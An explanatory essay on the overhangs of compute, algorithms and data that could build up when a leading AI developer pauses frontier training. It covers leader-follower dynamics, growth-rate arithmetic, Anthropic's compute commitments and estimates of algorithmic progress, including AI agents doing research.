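# Overhangs created when a leading AI developer pauses

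## What an overhang is and how a leader's pause could create one

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable AI models, which requires computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power, or "compute", means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and works. Data includes the practice tasks that developers set their models in training. If a developer stops building stronger models for a while, perhaps to make the existing ones safer, these inputs may keep accumulating. An overhang is the resulting stock of available inputs that could quickly raise capability but that nobody is yet using to do so. It can be a compute, algorithmic or data overhang, depending on which input has accumulated.

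Critics of pausing argue that a pause lets progress build up and then releases it suddenly, which is worse than a steady advance. The research group AI Impacts, in *Cruxes for overhang*, judged this objection "far too strong" in its usual form, but granted that some policies might create the problem.

### The leader, the follower and the distance between them

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI. The follower, or rival, is the one behind. The frontier is the capability of the strongest existing model, released or not.

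The distance between leader and follower can be measured in time or in capability. The lead is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. If the follower's best model in July matches one that the leader finished in March, the lead is four months. The capability gap is the difference between their best models on some scale of ability, such as a score on a battery of tests. The size of the gap in this example depends on how fast the leader has improved since March.

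The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds the concept of catch-up time, the number of months a leader could make no progress and still remain ahead. Catch-up time can differ from the lead because a follower advances partly on the leader's knowledge, which it gets through publications, copied model outputs, staff who change jobs, or theft. This flow of knowledge is called diffusion, and it decreases as the follower nears a leader that has nothing new to copy.

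Most of the attention is on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating its own engineering to surpassing top human experts. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project says takeoff starts when AI companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than give up AI, and ends when AI beats top experts in virtually all cognitive work. During takeoff, models do more and more of the research that produces their successors, so each advance can speed up the next. A "fast" takeoff is a short one. A pause at the start of takeoff holds back a process that would otherwise be speeding up, so the size of the stock behind the pause matters a lot.

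### Four kinds of pause

A pause is a period in which a developer stops or sharply slows work to make its strongest models more capable. People use the word for several acts, and these have different lasting effects.

A developer can stop enlarging its training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, and still look for better methods, run small experiments and sell access to its existing models. AI Impacts treats a ceiling on training compute as the central example of a policy that might create an overhang, because the compute a developer could put into one run keeps growing while the ceiling prevents the run from growing with it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training after a summer of safety incidents.

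A stop to all capability research goes further. The AI Futures Project offers this as the simplest option for an American regulator, who could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), also considers a version in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. The AI Futures Project expects that even under a total stop, companies might generate data in advance for later training, and human engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run.

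A developer can also keep training new models without releasing them to the public. This is not strictly a pause, because the frontier includes unreleased models and keeps moving. AI Impacts points out that stopping releases alone does not prevent developers from learning how to build stronger models, to the extent that they learn from training rather than deployment. Finished models accumulate, and society loses much of its chance to get used to them gradually, since that largely depends on widespread use.

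"Pacing", which became the usual word for a slowdown in 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without necessarily stopping it. A government might require that a minimum share of compute go to customers and safety research, or allow companies to use only older models in their AI research. Some of each month's new chips and ideas still go into stronger models, so fewer are left unused than in a full pause.

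### Hardware waiting for an idea, and hardware waiting for permission

For years, "hardware overhang" had a different meaning. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the case in which software, rather than hardware, holds back human-level AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarized the argument.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears about as soon as anyone can afford a big enough machine. It takes up nearly all of that machine, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as chips improve. If insight is the bottleneck, chips go on getting cheaper long after they are good enough, and when somebody finally has the missing idea, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of the new AI at once, or a much larger or faster version of it. A late breakthrough would therefore be more abrupt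 than an early one. Sandberg thought abruptness dangerous because it would leave little time to make the AI docile and would tempt developers to compromise on safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same concept in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software for them does.

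In that story, chips are plentiful because the researchers are stuck, not because anyone chose to leave chips unused. In the newer sense, which is the one relevant to a leader's pause, the researchers know how to use the chips but hold back, by choice or because a rule requires it. AI Impacts' later essay defines an overhang as how far the leading developers could raise their models' capability at short notice if they wanted to and were allowed to, and suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute.

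The older sense is mostly about running copies of a finished model, while the newer one is mostly about training the next model. The two can combine. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. If the ratio is anything like that, whoever trains a much stronger model after a pause will also have the hardware to run a great many copies of it.

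### The worry as a chain of claims

Spelled out, the case that a pause backfires through an overhang rests on four claims.

1. Chips, methods and data go on growing during the pause.
2. The developer does not use that growth to build stronger models in the meantime.
3. Afterwards someone can turn the accumulated stock into capability quickly.
4. Capability that arrives quickly is more dangerous than the same capability arriving slowly.

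The conclusion needs all of them, and each can fail on its own.

The inputs to AI will probably keep growing during a pause, but this is not certain. Gan's models assume that installed compute keeps growing whatever the developer does. AI Impacts lists reasons why a halt might slow the inputs. Stronger models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers and speed up their work, and a developer that pauses gets less of these benefits. Some policies slow AI by limiting the inputs directly, for example by making chips more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas. Fewer inputs then accumulate, and AI Impacts sees no overhang problem in these cases.

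"Unused" chips can include ones that are busy. A chip that runs models for customers all day is part of the overhang if its owner could switch it to training on the day the pause ends. It counts much less if the owner has promised it to a customer for the next three years.

AI Impacts describes two simplified pictures of how fast progress could be after a pause. In one, a developer that resumes work leaps to the point on an underlying curve of progress where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it picks up where it left off and proceeds at the old rate, so a six-month pause sets it back six months permanently. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not know where. One reason to doubt the full leap is that a developer presumably handles a very large training run better if it did one a tenth of the size the year before. Catch-up growth is any progress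 that is faster than it would have been at the same capability without the pause. The amount of catch-up growth also depends on how the pause ends. If a rule lapses overnight, the whole stock becomes usable at once, while a ceiling that rises in steps makes it usable gradually. If a rule stays in force and nobody can evade it, the stock never matters.

The remaining concern is that speed itself is dangerous. AI Impacts asks how much better it is to spread two years' worth of progress over two years than to have no progress for two years and then all of it in a single jump. It leans towards gradual progress, reasoning that time for safety work is most valuable close to dangerous levels of capability, when researchers have powerful models to study, and that governments and auditors can prepare better when change is gradual. This is plausible, but not every way of counting risk supports it.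 Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use, and step hazard, the danger per unit of progress of creating a stronger one. Counted this way, a jump involves the same steps as gradual progress but fewer months at the capability levels in between. Speed then adds danger only if taking a step quickly is riskier than taking it slowly, which is what Gan takes the overhang worry to be.

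### A rival that draws level and a stock that is released

People who argue against pausing often describe two harms as if they were one. A rival could catch up with the leader, and capability could rise more steeply after the pause. AI Impacts treats the loss of a leading lab's lead and the overhang as separate harms of a cap on training compute.

If a leader pauses alone, its follower keeps using new chips and methods as they become available, so it has no unused stock of them when the pause ends. The gap between the two narrows because the follower advances, through its own research and whatever it can still copy, while the leader stands still. The leader does have an unused stock, since it has more chips than before the pause and perhaps better methods that it has never tried at full scale. If both pause, the gap stays the same and each has a stock.

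A follower could steal part of a leader's stock and make a jump of its own. Methods that the leader has found but not yet applied are worth stealing, and the AI Futures Project considers American AI companies far from secure against a determined state. Such theft is another case of diffusion, and the remedy is better security, regardless of one's view on pausing.

The two harms also trade off against each other, which critics of pausing seldom mention. If the leader resumes by jumping to where it would have been without the pause, the rise is as steep as anyone feared, but the leader regains its lead. If it instead resumes at its old rate, there is no sudden rise, but it doesn't recover the months it gave up. AI Impacts notes that both outcomes depend on the same unknown. A single pause therefore can't cause both the full overhang and the full loss of the lead, though a real one may well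 cause some of each. A follower that gets ahead during the pause might also do something that the leader couldn't undo by catching up later.

The size of an overhang also depends on how long the pause lasts. A country that pauses alone and intends to stay ahead has to resume before its rival catches up, which limits how large the overhang can grow. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could last for years, potentially decades, and could leave behind what it calls "dry tinder", a large amount of compute not being used for capability research. That compute might enable a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The group regards the problem as less important for a pause within one country.

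### Why the question is live

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require because, they said, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

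Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the labs' position to a problem in game theory in which all may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar problem in a formal model of racing firms that learn only after a delay whether a rival has stopped. Each firm would prefer that everyone stop, but dislikes being the first to concede. The signatories' support for the statement also varied. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, quoted several of them, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

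The competitive pressure in the statement is the fear that a rival will catch up. An agreement that bound every leading developer would remove most of that fear. It would also make long pauses possible for the first time, and the most compute would be available after those pauses.

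## Compute that builds up while a leader waits

Compute is the easiest part of an overhang for outsiders to measure, because developers buy it in bulk and tell investors about it. The amount that builds up during a pause depends on why training runs have been growing, and on which of those causes continue when one developer stops training stronger models.

### Why training runs grow

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Two trends explain nearly all of this growth. The cost of a run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49% a year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of a little over fivefold a year. Spending accounts for about three quarters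 of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

A developer can put more compute into one run by buying more chips, giving the run a larger share of them, or keeping them on it for longer. OpenAI seems to have mostly bought more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. If a developer's chips grow fourfold a year while its largest run grows fivefold, the run's share of them rises by about a quarter each year. This figure is rough because the two trends cover different companies, and the share can't rise further once a run uses all of the developer's chips. In an essay on construction times, Epoch AI expected that labs might keep up fivefold growth this way for another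 one or two years.

If only the leader pauses, computing will keep getting cheaper, because chipmakers design for the whole market and one customer's pause would hardly change Nvidia's plans. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which had as much compute as any lab at the end of 2025, used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply. The five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. But the leader benefits from cheaper computing only if it keeps buying chips, because the ones it already has do not get faster.

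The leader controls its own spending, but it decided on much of that spending years earlier. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the developer or its suppliers will have started any that open during a one-year pause before the pause began. Later orders depend on revenue and investors' patience, and a pause could reduce both.

The share of its chips that a leader uses for one training run does not build up during a pause. A leader that used a tenth of its chips for its last big run could use half for the first run after the pause, but it could also have done so before the pause. It might well do this if it is in a hurry to make up lost time. The resulting jump in compute would come from that hurry and would not require a stock of unused chips.

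### A one-year pause, worked through

Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 1 million H100s, uses a fifth of them (200,000) for its largest training run, and doubles its compute every six months, which is about OpenAI's pace. It then stops training stronger models for a year but still accepts every chip delivery. After two doublings, it ends the pause with the equivalent of 4 million H100s. A fifth of that is 800,000, so a run of the same length would use four times as much compute as the last one. On the same assumptions, the developer's compute would double during a six-month pause, grow 16-fold in two years and grow 64-fold in three.

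Without the pause, the developer would also have had 4 million chips by that date, but it would have trained models with 1.5, 2 and 3 million chips along the way. By pausing, it loses those intermediate models and the chance to learn from each before building the next.

The result depends heavily on how much the developer buys during the pause. At this pace, it had 250,000 chips a year before the pause and added 750,000 over that year, for a total of one million when the pause began. If it spends the same amount again during the first year of the pause, it can buy about 1.1 million chips at the better price, and its stock slightly more than doubles. If it takes no deliveries, its stock does not grow. After one year, the stock could therefore be anywhere from one to four times its starting size, and most of that range depends on whether spending keeps rising.

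Six months is also a fast doubling time. The global stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The leading labs are growing faster than the world as a whole, with Anthropic's spending on compute rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

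Construction times may slow the buildup of compute. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and using it. Simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, and accounting for these delays moved it to around 2035. The estimate is uncertain, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. If it is roughly right, compute would grow by a smaller factor during a one-year pause in 2029 than during one in 2026.

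### The estimate of 32,000

A much larger number, 32,768, comes from a reader's comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter imagined a three-year pause in the largest training runs and multiplied three factors. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times as much compute for the same money. Algorithms, which the commenter said had historically improved faster than hardware, would give at least another factor of 64. Developers' willingness to pay for a single run would double each year, for a further factor of 8.

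| Factor over three years | Commenter's figure | At the rates Epoch AI measures | If only the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 64 | 3.3 | Continues, but only for new purchases |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 43 | Depends on revenue and investors |
| Better algorithms | 64 | Does not enlarge the run | Continues if research does |

The hardware factor of 64 is implausibly high. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card ran models faster than its predecessor, and the estimate assumed that the same speedup would happen three times in three years. A 49% annual improvement in the price-performance of AI chips compounds to a factor of 3.3 over that time. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a particular three years could turn out better or worse than this, but a factor of 64 would be extraordinary.

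The commenter's estimate of spending growth was low compared with the trend, since growth of 3.5-fold a year compounds to 43-fold over three years. But a pause is more likely to disturb spending than the other factors. A developer that has released nothing better for three years would have to persuade somebody to pay for a training run costing 43 times as much as its last. The industry might also struggle to build that much computing capacity, with capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year.

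Better algorithms make a training run of a given size more productive, and it is fair to count them when estimating how capable the next model will be, but they do not make the run larger. Some of the commenter's evidence was about hobbyists who had found ways to run existing models faster, which does not necessarily help anyone train a new one.

Without counting better algorithms, a training run after three years would be about 140 times as large on the measured trends, about 26 times as large with the commenter's own figure for spending, and 3.3 times as large with flat spending. If one accepts the commenter's factors of 64 for algorithms and 8 for spending and corrects only the hardware factor, the total falls from about 32,000 to about 1,700. That is still a very large jump, so the commenter is still right that a long pause followed by a full release would be abrupt. This applies mainly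 to pauses that bind everyone, because a leader acting alone is unlikely to keep its lead for three years. Over six months, training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.2 if the trend continued.

### Does a pause slow its own inputs?

The commenter was replying to an argument that the inputs would not keep growing at their old rates. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* attributes advances at the frontier to chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes the software for very large training runs and the concentration of skilled people in one place. Demand for nearly all of these comes partly from developers trying to build stronger models. If those developers stop, chipmakers invest less in new designs and factories, funders pay for less research, and fewer people enter the field.

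The essay adds that many of these inputs depend on one another in sequence. A developer that resumes with plenty of chips may still have to build the software to use them together, and only then find the next obstacle. Much of the supposed overhang could therefore take nearly as long to work through after the pause as it would have without one. The author would expect a sharper jump if a pause held back only one input while the others kept growing.

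Both sides cited the chip shortage of 2023. The essay's author thought that manufacturers who had expanded cautiously in a boom would be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back. The commenter thought that a shortage meant unmet demand, so production would continue. Others pointed out that physical limits restrict how fast companies can build factories, that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, and that growing numbers of people would keep using existing AI models. One doubted that a pause would discourage recruits unless it lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue. The author replied by asking whether labs would really keep raising their spending along a smooth curve through a ten-year pause.

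Another reader thought the disagreement was about the kind of pause. The essay's logic would mostly work if all AI research stopped, but this reader thought the only realistic pause was a ban on just the largest training runs. Under that ban, about 90% of the overhang would remain, because existing models are valuable enough that people would keep buying chips and improving methods.

The evidence from 2026 mostly supports that reply. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model that estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. In such a market, someone else will want almost any chip that a developer stops using for training.

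Demand from the leading labs is nonetheless becoming harder to replace. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about 80% of the total, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If the other leading labs divide their compute in the same way, which is uncertain, a halt to all research at the top five would free up to two fifths of the world's AI compute, enough to affect chipmakers' sales. In an illustration from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold. They would take about 30% of the new capacity from the start and hold about 80% of all AI compute within five years. The essay's argument was weak when training runs were a modest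 part of the chip market, and it gets stronger as the labs' share of that market grows.

It also works slowly, because a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. A one-year pause would end long before a cancelled factory reduced the supply of chips. With a long pause, the shortfall would arrive late and continue after the pause ended, so capability would rise more gradually than a simple extrapolation of the chip supply suggests.

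All of this assumes that most buyers cut back together. When one developer pauses and its rivals keep buying, total demand for chips barely falls. Chipmakers keep improving their products, and rivals can take the deliveries that the leader declines. Inputs specific to the leader may grow more slowly, such as its revenue, its recruitment and its engineers' experience with ever larger runs. The essay's argument then implies that the leader is less likely to make a sudden jump, but not that its rivals will slow down.

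### What happens to the idle chips

A leader cannot easily stop its own chips from arriving. Anthropic, which filed to go public in 2026, disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). An amendment a week later raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that most of it is for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

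Some of these commitments are less binding than others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights. A Reuters report, published by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, describes a confidential draft of the prospectus that listed $518 billion of spending, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. Anthropic wrote of one contract in the draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

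Anthropic's payments due over the next year come to more than $190 million a day, and it would owe most of that even if the chips sat unused. A developer might leave some chips idle for a few weeks after an accident, but it is hard to imagine one doing so for a year.

During a pause, a developer could use its extra chips to serve customers instead. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers who ran into usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers, so a large number of extra chips would probably be put to use quickly. They would still be part of the overhang, because Anthropic could move many of them back to training as soon as the pause ended, though it would lose sales and anger customers. In mid-2026 its outstanding obligations to customers under contract were about $10.8 billion, less than its revenue in the second quarter alone. Most of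 its customers can leave with little or no notice, and Anthropic has promised few of them capacity far ahead. That is changing a little, as the company offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

The leader could instead move the chips to safety research. This seems the best use of a pause meant for safety, but it barely reduces the overhang, since the same chips could begin a training run the next day. It also brings in no money. It is unclear whether safety researchers could make good use of several times as much compute at short notice, since they would also need good experiments to run.

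The last possibility is to release chips to other companies, which has already happened, though not as part of a pause. In May 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer and by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first Colossus data centre and part of the second, while xAI trained its next model at the second site. The first site held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million, so the first site increased its total by up to 30%. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

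A paused leader could make the same kind of deal. It would recover its costs and could have the chips back within three months, so they would remain part of its overhang. In the meantime a rival would be training on them. Of the four uses, this is the only one that directly speeds up the follower.

Rivals might get the leader's chips even if the leader did not choose to release them, because a pause that bankrupted it would leave its compute intact and under someone else's control. Anthropic leases much of its equipment through companies that borrowed money to buy it, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes what happens if the payments stop. Broadcom, which supports one set of leases, can take over the lease on the chips or arrange their sale. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, can take over the lease on at least one of the data centres.

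That danger is remote for a short pause. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, nearly twice what it owes over the next year, and it was earning about $17 billion a quarter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans its purchases around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of what it expects. But savings would not cover the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, and Anthropic states in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It looks able to afford a year without a stronger model, but a pause of several years would require customers to keep paying more for models that rivals had probably surpassed, unless the rivals had stopped as well.

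## Algorithms and data that build up without new frontier models

During a pause, a developer's researchers can keep testing methods on small models while its staff and suppliers prepare data. The resulting stock of methods and data is much harder for outsiders to measure than compute because developers keep most of it secret. Some of it loses value if unused.

### Progress without a larger model

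Researchers usually try a new method on small models first, comparing results with and without it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, similarly trained small language models with different combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs took 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, while GPT-4's training took roughly two million times as many. A limit on frontier training runs would not affect experiments of this size.

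Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, which has been falling about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this decline to distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. During a pause, a developer could keep distilling its best model into smaller ones, but a small model is unlikely to become much more capable than the larger one this way, so the reductions in compute would probably shrink after a while. Until then, the same chips could run more AI research assistants or generate more training data.

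A finished model can also become more capable if its developer gives it tools, such as a program for running code, or trains it further. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates showing that one such technique usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. On some mathematics and science tests, teaching models to reason at length before they answer helped as much as increasing training compute about tenfold.

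OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*. For 18 months, its gains came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

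A developer could therefore stop pretraining, the first long stage in which a model learns from text, and still advance the frontier. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit based on that measure alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning. If the developer also stops the training that follows pretraining, better techniques for it accumulate unused.

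### How fast efficiency rises

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less compute to get the same result. If reaching a certain test score takes 100 units of training compute this year and 25 next year, efficiency has risen fourfold. "Effective compute" is how much compute the developer would have needed to get its current results with the old methods. Its growth equals the efficiency gain multiplied by the growth in actual compute. Most estimates count better data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

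The estimates vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that pretraining efficiency rose about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about sixfold by comparing models across many tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues added up the effects of known inventions between 2012 and 2023 and got 2.1-fold. Patel and Han measured only 1.57-fold in their small models. Epoch AI's essay, which includes later stages of training, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

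Estimates vary partly because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, which leaves researchers with few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would mean that efficiency rises more than 200 million-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but require assumptions. Ho's model was based on the assumption that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

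In the earlier example, the pausing developer's compute doubles every six months. If the developer also improves its methods at one of these rates, its effective compute for the first run after the pause grows as follows.

| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after a six-month pause | After a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 2.5× | 6.3× |
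| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 2.9× | 8.4× |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 3.5× | 12× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.9× | 24× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 6.3× | 40× |

For example, a threefold efficiency gain makes the one-year figure 4 × 3 = 12. The LessWrong commenter's factor of 64 for better algorithms amounts to fourfold progress a year, well within the range of these estimates.

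### Methods that need large runs

The table is based on two doubtful assumptions, that better methods help equally at every scale and that researchers would find them just as quickly without large runs.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, the type of model behind most current chatbots, and undid its improvements to measure how much each had raised efficiency. Together, the improvements they tested had raised it less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for other inventions brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

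The researchers then trained Transformers and an older type of model, the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with size, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers gave a gain of about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. These two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

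This matters a lot for an overhang because developers already use Transformers. Their advantage over LSTMs will be even greater in the next large run, but only because that run will use more compute, which the table already counts. Only methods that are new since the pause began belong to the algorithmic stock. If progress during a one-year pause came only from small improvements of the kind that contributed 2.6-fold over 11 years, efficiency would rise about 9%, and effective compute would grow 4.4-fold instead of 8.4-fold.

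A new invention as important as the Transformer would change that, but nobody can plan when one will arrive. The study also has large gaps. Its LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so its figures for 2023 are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and it didn't test reinforcement learning or run its own experiments on data. Epoch AI's essay notes that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods whose benefits grow with scale. The 9% is therefore probably too low for a lab that is also improving its data and reinforcement learning.

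Improvements also tend to overlap. Multiplying the individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a 22-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the combined model was only about eight times as efficient. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models over six years. These multiply to 44-fold, but the gain measured together was about 15-fold. A paused lab that tests dozens of ideas separately could easily overestimate how much they will help when combined in one large run.

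Small experiments can also mislead researchers about what works. The Kaplan scaling laws, an influential set of formulas from 2020, described how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that developers should be using considerably more data. The two approaches perform similarly at the sizes tested in 2020 but diverge in larger runs, so more experiments at the original scale might never have exposed the mistake. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has also described many ideas that look good in small models but fail in large ones.

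Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would slow both the discovery and the use of better methods. This is plausible for pretraining, but a cap could also have the opposite effect. Researchers who can't count on a larger run next year have more reason to look for methods that need far less compute, and some of these might also work well at scale. Labs already have strong reasons to look for such methods, so it is unclear how much extra effort a cap would produce.

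Methods that help only at scale can still be part of an overhang if researchers find them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. Under that assumption, a breakthrough during a pause would have little effect at first. Once the pause ended, the developer could apply it in a training run that also used all the new chips, and get both gains at once.

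### When AI agents do the research

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make these methods accumulate faster. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised.

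The figure is rough. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. One instance of Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another rated how much of the work AI was doing. Claude did not work entirely on its own in any category, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

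AI doing a larger share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Other analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

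Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic would also have had reason to give its faster researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, where the labour can come from people or AI.

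The same formula gives rough estimates for different kinds of pause. If a developer stops its large runs and uses the freed chips to double its research compute, methods improve about 37% faster with the same researchers. If it cuts research compute to a twentieth, they still improve at about a quarter of the old rate. Progress stops only if research compute falls to zero. The formula is too simple to trust at such extremes, partly because it ignores the need for large test runs, but it suggests that a surprising amount of progress could continue even if research almost stopped.

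AI labour is also easy to expand in a pause. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. A developer that had stopped its large training runs could devote far more chips to this work. More agents would not necessarily speed up research in proportion, since they would compete to run experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that researchers would need to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress.

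The agents would not improve much during a pause that covered all training of stronger models. Claude's share of Anthropic's work probably grew so fast in 2026 partly because new versions of Claude kept arriving. During a pause, the developer would still get the speedup from its existing models, plus some more as people learned to use them better, but it would lose the further acceleration from new models. Its stock of algorithmic improvements would grow faster than with human researchers alone, but more slowly than if it had kept improving its agents.

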